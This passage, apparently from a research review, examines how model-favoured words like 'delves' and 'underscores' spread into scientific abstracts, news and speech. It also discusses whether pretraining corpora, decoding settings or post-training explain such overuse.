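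Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set raises this minimum, because different abstracts contain different marker words. Kobak and colleagues did this with two sets that had no words in common. The gap was 13.6 points for a set of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 points for a set of ten common ones, including "additionally", "crucial", "insights" and "within". They averaged the two gaps to estimate that models helped to write at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. By comparison, the words "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021, at the peak of the COVID-19 literature.

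The minimum holds only if the projection is right and the surplus comes from models. Authors who picked up "crucial" from reading and used it in their own sentences would add to the surplus without having used a model. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such borrowing from model use, but they expect borrowing to have a much smaller and slower effect.

The bound also varies with how carefully authors edit. It was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for Chinese papers in computational fields. Native speakers may use models less, or may be better at noticing and deleting words typical of model output.

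### The 21 focal words

The excess-vocabulary method requires no model output. It links models to the surge through the timing of the surge and the kind of words involved. Juzek and Ward tested the link directly with a three-step filter.

The two researchers first compared each word's rate in PubMed abstracts from 2020 with its rate in abstracts from 2024, up to early May. About 7,300 words had risen significantly. Starting with the largest percentage increases, the researchers independently removed words whose rise had an obvious explanation, until they had 50 words without one. They removed "omicron" because a coronavirus variant explains its rise, and they also removed "metaverse".

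The second step was to list the words that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more in its generated abstracts than human authors did. In the third step, Juzek and Ward kept only the unexplained words that were also on this list. "Mash" had become ten times as frequent for no obvious reason, but ChatGPT does not overuse it, so it dropped out. The filter left 21 focal words, six of which appear here:

| Word | PubMed 2020 (opm) | PubMed 2024 (opm) | Increase | ChatGPT-3.5 (opm) |
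|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 6,697% | 183 |
| showcasing | 0.59 | 8.79 | 1,396% | 30 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 904% | 60 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 611% | 163 |
| emphasizing | 8.30 | 41.27 | 397% | 138 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 278% | 319 |

"Delves" has by far the largest percentage increase, but "underscores" gained almost three times as many occurrences.

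Of the 50 unexplained words, 29 failed the last step, so a sudden rise in a word's use is weak evidence of model use unless a model overuses that word. Some of the 29 may have failed because the sample of generated abstracts was small for rare words, or because authors used models other than ChatGPT-3.5.

Juzek and Ward also note that nearly all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Comparing 2020 with 2024 counts that growth as part of the surge, whereas a projection from the earlier trend subtracts it. The difference is negligible for "delves", but it could matter for a word like "advancements", whose frequency less than quadrupled.

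### From 13.5% to 89%

By December 2025, 89% of biomedical papers in PubMed Central, an archive of full texts, showed an excess of model-associated vocabulary. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, obtained this figure from 1.19 million open-access papers and the 379 style words of the earlier study. They treated the observed share of texts with a marker word, q, as a mixture:

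q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Here β is the share of texts that a model helped to write, p_human is the share of unaided texts that contain the word, and p_LLM is the share of model-assisted texts that contain it. The team estimated p_human by fitting a line to the 2018–2022 data and extending it. Estimating p_LLM is harder because nobody knows which models and prompts authors used.

Estimates based on a single model's word rates are erratic, as Juzek and Ward's figures show. If every 2024 abstract was either unaided, with words at their 2020 rates, or written by ChatGPT-3.5 at the rates in the table, β would be 8% for "delves", 24% for "intricate" and 73% for "underscores". For "underscore" without the final s, it would be an impossible 271%, because the published rate of 36.4 opm is twice ChatGPT-3.5's rate of 18.1. Authors must have used other models or prompts, or kept some words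 more readily than others. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that measured p_LLM by prompting models and applied it to the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 18% and the other 35%.

Their own solution was to replace p_LLM with the highest value it can have, which is 1:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, 17 points above the projected 33%. Dividing that gap by the 67% of abstracts that would not have contained the word anyway raises the lower bound to 25%. The team then tried sets of marker words of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors, and kept the one with the highest result. With a large enough set, nearly every text contains at least one marker, so p_LLM is close to 1 and the team treats the bound as an estimate.

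The distance between the two headline figures has several sources:

| Measure | Text | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess gap | PubMed abstracts | 2024 | 13.5% |
| New estimator | PubMed Central abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| New estimator | Full papers | 2024 | 52% |
| New estimator | Full papers | 2025 | 77% |
| New estimator | Full papers | December 2025 | 89% |

The first step, from 13.5% to 31%, changes both the estimator and the collection, since the later study covers only open-access papers with a standard set of sections. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, separated the two effects by applying both approaches to the same abstracts. The gap was 20.6 points for 2025 and 33.0 points for 2026, while the new estimator gave 41.9% and 72.1%, so changing the estimator alone can double the result.

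Moving from abstracts to full papers adds another 21 points because a paper counts if a model helped with any part of it, and full papers are much longer (a median of 5,156 words, against 248 for abstracts). The 89% is therefore the estimated share of papers that had some help from a model, not the share of text that models wrote. When the team took a random 255-word passage from each full paper, the estimate for December 2025 was 40%. It was 68% for passages from Discussion sections and 32% for those from Methods sections.

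Holzwarth and colleagues validated the estimator on simulated data. They generated 100,000 texts a year with 500 marker words and a known share of model-assisted texts, and recovered that share to within two percentage points at every level from 0 to 100%. This shows that the arithmetic works when the human frequencies are right, but it doesn't test the projection, because unaided writing in the simulation didn't change between periods.

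With large marker sets, the estimate depends heavily on the projection. In 2025, 96% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained a word from the set the team used to compare countries. If the expected share without models is 94%, the formula gives 2/6, or 33%. If it is 95%, the result is 1/5, or 20%. A one-point error in the projection would therefore shift the estimate by 13 points. The team's published figure is 37% for these countries and 72% for the rest of the world, where marker words were less common to begin with and the formula is more stable.

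Surveys provide a check that does not depend on word counts. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing, close to the 77% estimate for full papers that year. The agreement is worse for 2024, when 28% of 5,229 researchers surveyed that spring said they had used a model to edit a paper, compared with an estimate of 52% for the year. Holzwarth and colleagues suspect that people under-report their use. Co-authorship could also contribute, since a paper with five authors can show signs of model use even if only one of them used a chatbot.

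### News and journals in other languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same effect in news. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini completed up to 100,000 half-sentences from 2020 and 2021 news, and Juzek compared its continuations with the real second halves, as Juzek and Ward had done with Llama. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Turkish and Chinese.

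Juzek then tracked each language's top 20 words in published news from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024. The words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was +15.1%. Comparison words, which the model and people use about equally often, became 4.5% less common. The largest increases were in Romanian (88.9%) and German (70.8%). The English words rose by 25.5%, far less than the focal words did in scientific abstracts.

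In eight languages the words became rarer, with the largest falls in Persian (33.2%), Japanese (29.9%) and Korean (22.2%). The changes were statistically significant in all 34 languages, including these eight, but even small changes can be significant when each corpus contains millions of sentences. A more serious problem is that the corpus consists of shuffled sentences without information about their sources, so Juzek could not check whether the mix of newspapers had changed. A change in the mix could make the words rarer or more common.

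The fall in Korean may also be explained by the news data ending too early, judging by Korean journabstracts. Lee analysed 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026 and found no excess in 2023. The excess appeared in late 2024, about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles, and grew quickly in 2025. By 2026, the verb 시사하다 ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. Plainer verbs became rarer, and 알아보다 ("look into") fell to about a quarter of its expected frequency. However, news and journal articles are different genres, so the fall in Korean news may have a separate cause.

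Lee's study also has the more thorough controls. Lee ran the method on years before ChatGPT to measure how much apparent excess arises without any model. For sets of words, it was at most 2.9 points, compared with 33.0 points in 2026. To test whether new research topics were responsible, Lee paired each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal, and the excess remained. In a stricter test, three language models classified the marker words. Keeping only those that all three classified as style words reduced the excess from 33.0 to 14.7 points, so its size depends heavily on what counts as style.

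The favoured words changed during the surge. The verb for "contribute" rose to 11.9% of Korean abstracts in 2025 and fell back to 7.8% in 2026, while the adjective for "structural" continued to rise. Lee had models from three companies write abstracts for comparison. A Korean model released in December 2024 used the set of words that had peaked in published abstracts that year. This is consistent with successive generations of models favouring different words.

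### Em dashes in medRxiv

Punctuation can surge as well. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, counted em dashes in 69,632 medRxiv preprints, which are medical papers posted before peer review. Czuma did not use PubMed because it replaces typographic characters, and a search there for em dashes returned none. Czuma registered the analysis plan before computing the results. The main measure, the share of Discussion sections with at least one em dash, rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% after it.

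| Year | Discussions with an em dash |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.00% |
| 2021 | 4.61% |
| 2022 | 4.00% |
| 2023 | 4.42% |
| 2024 | 8.03% |
| 2025 | 20.30% |

The excess-vocabulary formula can also be applied to these figures. The share fell between 2021 and 2022, so the projection for 2024 stays at 4.00%, which gives an excess gap of 4.0 points and a ratio of 2.0. With the same baseline, the gap for 2025 is 16.3 points and the ratio is 5.1.

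Czuma planned two tests that could have undermined the result. He first split the period before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date and found a change of only 0.13 points, so em dash use was not already rising. He then checked sections that few authors would polish with a model. The share rose from 0.22% to 0.46% in Acknowledgments and stayed near zero in Data Availability statements. If medRxiv's software had started converting hyphens to em dashes, those sections should have changed as well.

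The timing is harder to explain, because the share barely moved in 2023, when marker words were already surging. Czuma suggests that researchers adopted the tools gradually and that the tools improved, but cannot separate the two effects. Slow adoption alone does not fit well, because authors who had ChatGPT rewrite a Discussion in 2023 would have brought in its punctuation along with its vocabulary. It seems more likely that later models use the em dash more often than ChatGPT did in 2023, or that authors began to leave more of a model's wording unchanged.

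An em dash is weak evidence of AI use in any single paper. Among 2025 preprints, 32.1% of those whose authors declared using AI for writing had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of the others.

### Notorious words and spoken English

"Delve" became less common in abstracts after it became widely known as a sign of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked words in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, two widely cited papers named words such as "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing" as signs of ChatGPT. Those words and "delve" began to decline in April. "Significant" and "additionally", which a less-cited paper had named in the same month, continued to rise. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors still use models but remove the words that might reveal it.

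A change in the models could also explain the decline. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, uses "delves" far less than ChatGPT-3.5. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began before the release. That is a good argument that the release didn't start the decline, but new models could still have prolonged it.

Authors' choices may also explain why "underscore" has outlasted "delve". In ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, "delves" is three times as common as "underscores", but in PubMed abstracts from 2024, "underscores" is more common. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the model-associated terms it tracked in PubMed Central full texts. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that authors leave it in because "These findings underscore the importance" sounds like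 normal academic prose, whereas "delve" seems less academic, so authors are more likely to reword it.

Unscripted conversation shows whether people have adopted the words themselves, since nobody can paste a model's sentence into it. Conference talks are weaker evidence because speakers often prepare a text, which a model may have helped to write. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that "significant" had become more common in machine-learning talks as well as in abstracts.

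Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by using podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. They compared each word with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same frequency trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than its control predicted. In sports podcasts, it appeared slightly less often than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more frequent, though only 13 of the increases were statistically credible.

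"Delve" then fell in speech too, to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample across all topics. The fall below the old level suggests that speakers now avoid the word, which supports Geng and Trotta's account of the abstracts. If people had merely stopped hearing it from ChatGPT, its frequency should have returned to the old level. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, remained elevated.

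"Underscore" became rarer in the same podcasts while it surged in papers. Most podcasters don't write biomedical abstracts, but the contrast suggests that the word reaches papers mainly through text generated by models rather than through a change in how people talk.

Yakura and colleagues also tested a chatbot's effect on individuals in an experiment with 496 participants. The chatbot used one of two synonyms during a picture-guessing game, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a short exchange, but not that they keep them for months.

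### What published text says about training

The surge is strong evidence that researchers publish text that models wrote or influenced. Its timing, the predominance of style words and the overlap with models' own output all support this, and no other explanation accounts for all three. The evidence is weak for individual papers. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek warns that causality is "really hard to show" even for whole corpora, and the article stresses that an author who writes "delve" has not necessarily used ChatGPT.

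The surge also indicates which model-favoured words remain after authors remove the ones they dislike, but not which training stage created the preference. If three models all used "underscores" at 60 opm, one because of its pretraining corpus, another because of its fine-tuning examples and the third because of raters' preferences, abstracts written with any of them would show the same rise in the word. In the sum of doublings, a surge reflects only the total on the left-hand side, diluted by unaided writing and by authors' edits.

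The turnover of favoured words also does not show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible, because a new model version can differ from the previous one in its corpus, fine-tuning examples and preference data all at once. Published model text enters later training corpora too, so a high count of "underscore" in a recent corpus may be a result of models' overuse of the word rather than its cause.

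## Comparing model output with the pretraining corpus

The simplest explanation for an overused word is that it is common in the pretraining corpus and the model reproduces its frequency. Pretraining encourages this, because the training loss falls as the model's next-token probabilities approach the frequencies in the corpus. If the probabilities matched those frequencies perfectly and text were sampled without a prompt, the base / corpus term in the sum of doublings would be zero, and any overuse by the base model would come from the corpus / human term.

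Word frequencies in the corpus do affect a model's behaviour. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four public corpora, using the same recipe each time. They measured how well each corpus matched the vocabulary of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

UCE stands for unigram cross-entropy, Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. UCE is lower when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. For the largest models, ranking the corpora by UCE gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on all eight benchmarks compared. Kim and colleagues then removed documents that matched seven target tasks poorly. With one corpus, accuracy on those tasks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that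 UCE fell, while accuracy on four other tasks showed no such trend. These benchmarks mostly test which of several given answers has the highest probability, so the results don't show which words a model would produce in free text.

The influence of frequency is strongest early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examined questions such as which of two countries has the larger area. At first, accuracy was high only when the correct country's name appeared much more often in the training text than the other country's name. The bias weakened later but did not disappear.

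### Frequency in the right context

A count over the whole corpus is a poor test of the simple explanation, because a prompt calls for a particular kind of text. A word's overall rate is an average over genres:

overall rate = Σ (genre's share of the corpus × word's rate in that genre)

Suppose that scientific abstracts make up 2% of a corpus and contain "intricate" at 20 occurrences per million (opm), while the other 98% contains it at 1 opm. The overall rate is 1.38 opm. Compared with that rate, a base model that writes abstracts with "intricate" at 20 opm would seem to overuse the word more than fourteenfold, although it matches the rate in the corpus's abstracts exactly.

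The context can also be narrower than a genre. The corpus frequency of "delves" after "This study" is

count("This study delves") / count("This study")

If "delves" follows a particular pair of words 0.2% of the time in the corpus, and the base model also gives it a probability of 0.2% after those words, the corpus explains the model's choice. If the model gives it 5%, something else has raised the probability. Longer contexts make the match closer but leave fewer examples to count.

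Juzek's study of 34 languages matched contexts by having the model and the journalists continue the same half-sentences, so it didn't need to search a corpus. It counted whether a word appeared in the first 12 tokens of each continuation, so one repetitive continuation could not inflate the result. The shared half-sentences control for genre, but the study compares the model with people rather than with its training text.

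*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) shows how large the gap between model output and corpus can be when the two are not matched. The study compared 24 features of style in the output of 13 models with samples of 100,000 documents from two open corpora, the Pile and Dolma. "Delve into" was on average about 37 times as frequent in the output. The highest ratio, 178, came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so a large gap can exist before any post-training.

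Mahapatra attributes such gaps mainly to "context shift". The 15 prompts asked for essays on topics such as remote work and climate change, whereas the corpora contain every kind of document. This explanation is plausible, but Mahapatra didn't test it by counting "delve into" in only the essays within each corpus, and acknowledges that no experiment has yet verified the mechanism.

The ratio also depends on which corpus is used as the baseline. "Delve into" appeared about 0.6 times per million tokens in the sample from the Pile (about 18 occurrences) and 4.2 times per million in the sample from Dolma. Mahapatra used the Pile as the baseline for Llama because Meta has not released Llama's training data. With Dolma as the baseline, the ratio of 178 would fall to about 25.

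Formatting marks show even more clearly that the ratio depends on the reference corpus. Headers were 2,097 times as frequent in the output of a small OLMo assistant as in Dolma, and this value accounts for nearly all of the average ratio of 169 across the 13 models. But headers were about 800 times as frequent in the Pile sample as in the Dolma sample, so the same output would have a ratio of 2.6 against the Pile.

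### Searching trillions of tokens

Researchers can count words and phrases in an open corpus with a search index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that covers 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "This study delves" are next to each other, so the engine can count them by finding the first and the last. On one large corpus, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine can also return the distribution of the next token after a given phrase, which is required for a matched-context test. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens, but it can stay on disk and doesn't require graphics processors.

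The engine searches for tokens, not dictionary words. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used it to count medical diagnoses, explains that a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens and therefore the count. The four forms of the verb "underscore", each with and without a capital and a leading space, make 16 variants, but a query can join at most four alternatives with OR. The total would still include the noun for the character "_", which is common in discussions of code. When a search combines two terms, the engine only checks whether they occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. A researcher looking for "delves" in abstracts therefore can't just add a label for the genre to the query and has to retrieve documents and classify them.

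The search software Elasticsearch allows more flexible searches, with approximate matches and logical operators. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) used it to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens for the Swiss model Apertus. Earlier projects had used it to index smaller corpora, including the Pile.

Even a complete index would not show exactly what a model trained on. The Apertus index contains whole datasets from which the developers took only samples for the first phase of training, so its counts can be too high for that phase. Repetition makes counts too low. If an index lists a document once but the developers trained on it eight times, its words appeared in training eight times as often as the count suggests. A proper frequency test therefore needs the sampling weights as well as the text.

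### Stand-in corpora and Nigerian English

Juzek and Ward could only search stand-ins for ChatGPT-3.5's secret training corpus. The table gives some of the rates they found, in opm.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | arXiv abstracts | News | PubMed abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.17 | 3.20 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| advancements | 319.37 | 22.54 | 2.56 | 15.53 | 1.11 |
| intricate | 163.04 | 17.87 | 4.79 | 6.22 | 2.13 |
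| underscores | 60.39 | 4.95 | 1.90 | 4.91 | 0.90 |
| realm | 10.74 | 11.53 | 9.22 | 2.27 | 8.46 |
| boasts | 5.37 | 0.43 | 14.11 | 0.16 | 1.48 |

The result for "delves" does not depend on how OpenAI weighted these genres. An average of the four rates can't exceed the highest, 3.20 opm, so any mixture leaves at least a 57-fold gap. By the same reasoning, the gap is at least 14-fold for "advancements", 12-fold for "underscores" and 9-fold for "intricate". For "realm" and "boasts", a suitable mixture could explain the whole rate.

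Juzek and Ward downloaded the arXiv and Wikipedia texts in August 2024 and averaged the rates over all years. The collections therefore include some text written after ChatGPT's release, when "delves" had already surged in abstracts. Including this newer text makes the gap for "delves" look smaller than it would with older text alone, which strengthens their conclusion.

They also tested an explanation based on regional English. In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested that models use "delve" because it is more common in the English of the people who give feedback on their answers, for example in Nigeria. Hern's explanation places the cause in post-training, but it depends on a claim about word frequency. If that claim were true, a pretraining corpus with a large share of Nigerian text could have a similar effect.

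Juzek and Ward counted the focal words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties. They found no evidence that the words are especially common in any variety, so their analysis does not support the Nigerian English hypothesis.

It does not rule the hypothesis out either, because most of the collections contain only about a million words, and a test on samples that small could easily miss a threefold difference. If "delve" in all its forms occurs at 2 opm in one variety and 6 opm in another, the expected counts are 2 and 6, which give a G² of about 2.1, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. A difference large enough to explain the rate in ChatGPT's abstracts would be hard to miss, since 183 opm would mean about 183 uses in a million words. But Hern's explanation could hold even if the initial difference were small, because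 preference training could amplify it.

The stand-in corpora leave the pretraining explanation partly open because they don't include every genre in a web corpus. *Artificial Epanorthosis* describes copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages as a plausible but unmeasured source of the "not X but Y" construction. The same genres could favour "delve" or "boasts". A model does not write at the corpus's average rate, so if a request for an abstract triggers patterns from promotional summaries, those summaries would only need to contain "delves" at 183 opm. They would not have to raise the average for the whole corpus from 3.2 to 183 opm. A genre that makes up 5% of the corpus could only do that by containing the word at about 3,600 opm, which is hard to believe.

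Juzek and Ward's counts are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT-3.5 does not simply reproduce the way scientists write abstracts. They are weaker evidence that its pretraining corpus played no part, and Juzek and Ward suspect that training data influences word choice.

### The One-Word Census

Frequency is simpler to test with single-word answers because they have no surrounding prose to match. *The One-Word Census* gave 105 models 96 prompts that each had many valid answers, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations and at a requested temperature of 1. After merging plurals and spelling variants, the census compared 78,348 valid answers by exact match.

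In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

In the census, the favourite answer was the most common word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories, as measured by wordfreq, the frequency library that *Antislop* also uses for single words. If the models' choices followed word frequency, the favourite should be the most common word in every category. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in general text, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 different answers to "Pick a word".

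The census also calculated how often the models' favourite answer would appear if a program drew from the same answers in proportion to their general frequency. Its average share would be 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Across categories, the favourite's general frequency was almost uncorrelated with its share (+0.08).

Frequency had some influence on the other answers. Within categories, more common words tended to appear more often, with an average Spearman correlation of +0.30 (where 0 means no relationship between two rankings and 1 means identical rankings). The correlation was positive in 82 of the 95 categories. The census concludes that frequency affects which answers are available, but something else determines the favourite.

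Wordfreq does not distinguish between words with the same spelling. The census treats this as a bias in favour of the frequency explanation. That is true for flowers, because the past tense of "rise" adds to the count for "rose", but the bias can also go against the frequency explanation. If any model named "saw" as a tool, the past tense of "see" would make "saw" look far more common than "hammer".

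A more serious limitation is that a word's overall frequency can differ from its frequency in a particular context. "Potato" is common in recipes, but the comparison depends on how often it follows a phrase such as "a vegetable, for example a". Websites that list people's favourite words may contain "serendipity" much more often than ordinary text does, although the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 attempts. The result therefore shows that the model does not simply reproduce overall word frequency, but it could still have learned its preferred words from particular contexts in the corpus.

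Data from people give a rough idea of what those contexts might contain. For 20 of the categories, the census used published data, collected around 2004, on the first example that US undergraduates thought of. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of people's answers and 69% of the models'. For trees, 31% of people named the oak first. If the corpus reflects people's associations, it could explain why "oak" is a popular answer among the models, but not why they give almost no other answer.

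*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports a similar preliminary finding for metaphors. Models often compare time to a river and doubt to a shadow, and corpus frequency alone did not predict which images the models converged on. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse pretraining corpora directly, so this result also needs a test with matched contexts.

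### How decoding exaggerates a preference

A small preference from pretraining can become a large one without any change to the model. Decoding is the step in which software picks a token from the model's probabilities, and most settings favour the leading candidates. Temperature, written T, changes each probability p as follows:

new p = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

The sum covers all the candidates. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures increase the ratios between them. If two words have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, their ratio is 1.5 at temperature 1 and 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.8, at temperature 0.7. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would choose the first word every time.

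Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of most probable candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. The next table shows the effect of each setting if ten other words each have a probability of 0.05.

| Setting | First word | Second word | Each other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 43% | 24% | 3.3% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
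| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Fortier and colleagues measured this effect with a Llama 3.1 8B model they had fine-tuned on a small set of examples. They generated metaphors on five topics, changing the decoding settings but keeping the same weights. The most common image for each topic accounted for an average of 28% of the metaphors at temperature 1.2 and top-p 0.9, and 48% at temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. The most common image changed for only one topic under one setting, so decoding mainly affected how dominant that image was.

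Lowering the sampling temperature favors the most likely words and makes unlikely ones rarer. Suppose "delves" has a probability of 0.001 at some point in a text and the most likely word has 0.30. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the ratio between them from 300 to about 3,460, which makes "delves" rarer. Low temperatures can therefore explain the overuse of "delves" only if it is already among the most likely words in some contexts, such as after "This study".

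Every model in a comparison needs the same sampling settings. To measure the base / corpus term in the sum of doublings, researchers should sample at temperature 1 without top-p, because other settings change the word frequencies being measured. Mahapatra used a temperature of 0.7, so that setting may account for part of the measured gap between the base models and their corpora.

Outsiders often can't control the settings of commercial models. The census repeated its prompts at temperature 0, but the variety of answers fell for only 58 of the 105 models. The other 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Among those 58, WizardLM-2 went from giving some of the most unusual answers at temperature 1 to giving the most conventional of all 105 models at temperature 0. For models where the setting had no effect, the census can't separate a preference in the model from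 the effect of the provider's settings.

### Model-written text in recent corpora

Newer pretraining corpora contain text by earlier models, which makes their word counts harder to interpret. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages used in many training corpora. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025.

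This is well above the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found in English webpages from July 2026. But Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for their errors. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a corpus that favours prominent sites should contain less of this text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) warns that models have also modified a growing share of arXiv papers, which developers use as training data.

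Even a modest amount of model-written text can dominate the count of a rare word. Suppose people use "delves" at 0.5 opm, an older model uses it at 183 opm, and that model wrote 5% of the words in a new corpus. The corpus rate is then 0.05 × 183 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 9.6 opm, which is 19 times the human rate. A researcher would record more than four doublings in the corpus / human term and attribute the overuse to pretraining. That would be correct for the new model, but if post-training caused the older model's overuse, the original source would be post-training.

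Frequency lists have the same problem. Robyn Speer, who created the wordfreq library, explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that model-written text now skews word counts, and gives "delve" as an example. Wordfreq only covers text up to 2021, which makes it a better baseline for human writing, but it can't reflect later changes in human usage.

A corpus collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can't contain its output, although a few pages may contain output from earlier models. The Pile dates from 2020, so all of it predates ChatGPT. Larger corpora often need filtering. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) presents an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the 96 snapshots behind FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, run from summer 2013 to April 2024, so the last of them were made after ChatGPT's release. Researchers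 can leave out the later snapshots and recount word frequencies.

The early snapshots are not what a newer model trained on, so both counts are useful. They split the corpus term in two:

log₂(corpus / human) = log₂(full corpus / early corpus) + log₂(early corpus / human)

If "delves" occurs at 0.6 opm in the early snapshots of the invented corpus and at 9.6 opm in the full corpus, four of the doublings arose after the cutoff. Some of that increase may come from changing topics and people adopting new words, rather than from model-written text. But if a word is already frequent in the early snapshots, in the genre that the prompt calls for, ChatGPT can't have caused that frequency.

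## Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

A base model and its post-trained version share a pretraining corpus, so the corpus alone can't explain why one of them uses "nuanced" far more often than the other. Researchers can therefore compare the two even when the developer keeps the corpus secret, as Meta does with its Llama models. In the sum of doublings, the comparison covers everything that happens after the base model:

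log₂(final / base) = log₂(SFT / base) + log₂(preference-tuned / SFT)

Comparing the base model with its post-trained version measures only the left side of the equation. The two terms on the right stay unknown unless the developer also releases a checkpoint from between the stages.

### From two checkpoints to a word list

Juzek and Ward set out the procedure in their study of Llama 3.2 3B. It has seven steps:

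1. Choose two checkpoints with the same architecture and pretraining. They took Llama 3.2 3B Base and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Of the major developers, only Meta had released both kinds of model when they began.
2. Give both models the same prompts. They sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and dropped those with fewer than 40 words, which left 9,853. They then cut each abstract in half and asked both models to continue the first half as an academic article.
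3. Generate the continuations. The software stopped a model once it had written twice the length of the first half.
4. Clean the output. GPT-4o removed repeated sentences and remarks such as "Certainly, here is".
5. Tag each word with its lemma and part of speech, which took about 140 hours of computing.
6. Compare the frequencies. They used the chi-square test and percentage increases.
7. Check the result against people. The real second halves of the abstracts served as the human baseline.

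### What changed in Llama 3.2

The table shows some of the words with the largest increases.

| Word | Base (opm) | Instruct (opm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 16 |

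Base used "nuanced" only about once, so its ratio is uncertain, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 15.

Some of these words have no plainer synonym. A model that writes "generalizability" 32 times as often as its base model probably discusses the limits of a study more often, and one that writes "firstly" and "secondly" more often is listing more points. Part of the new vocabulary may therefore come from changes in what the model writes about and how it organizes an abstract.

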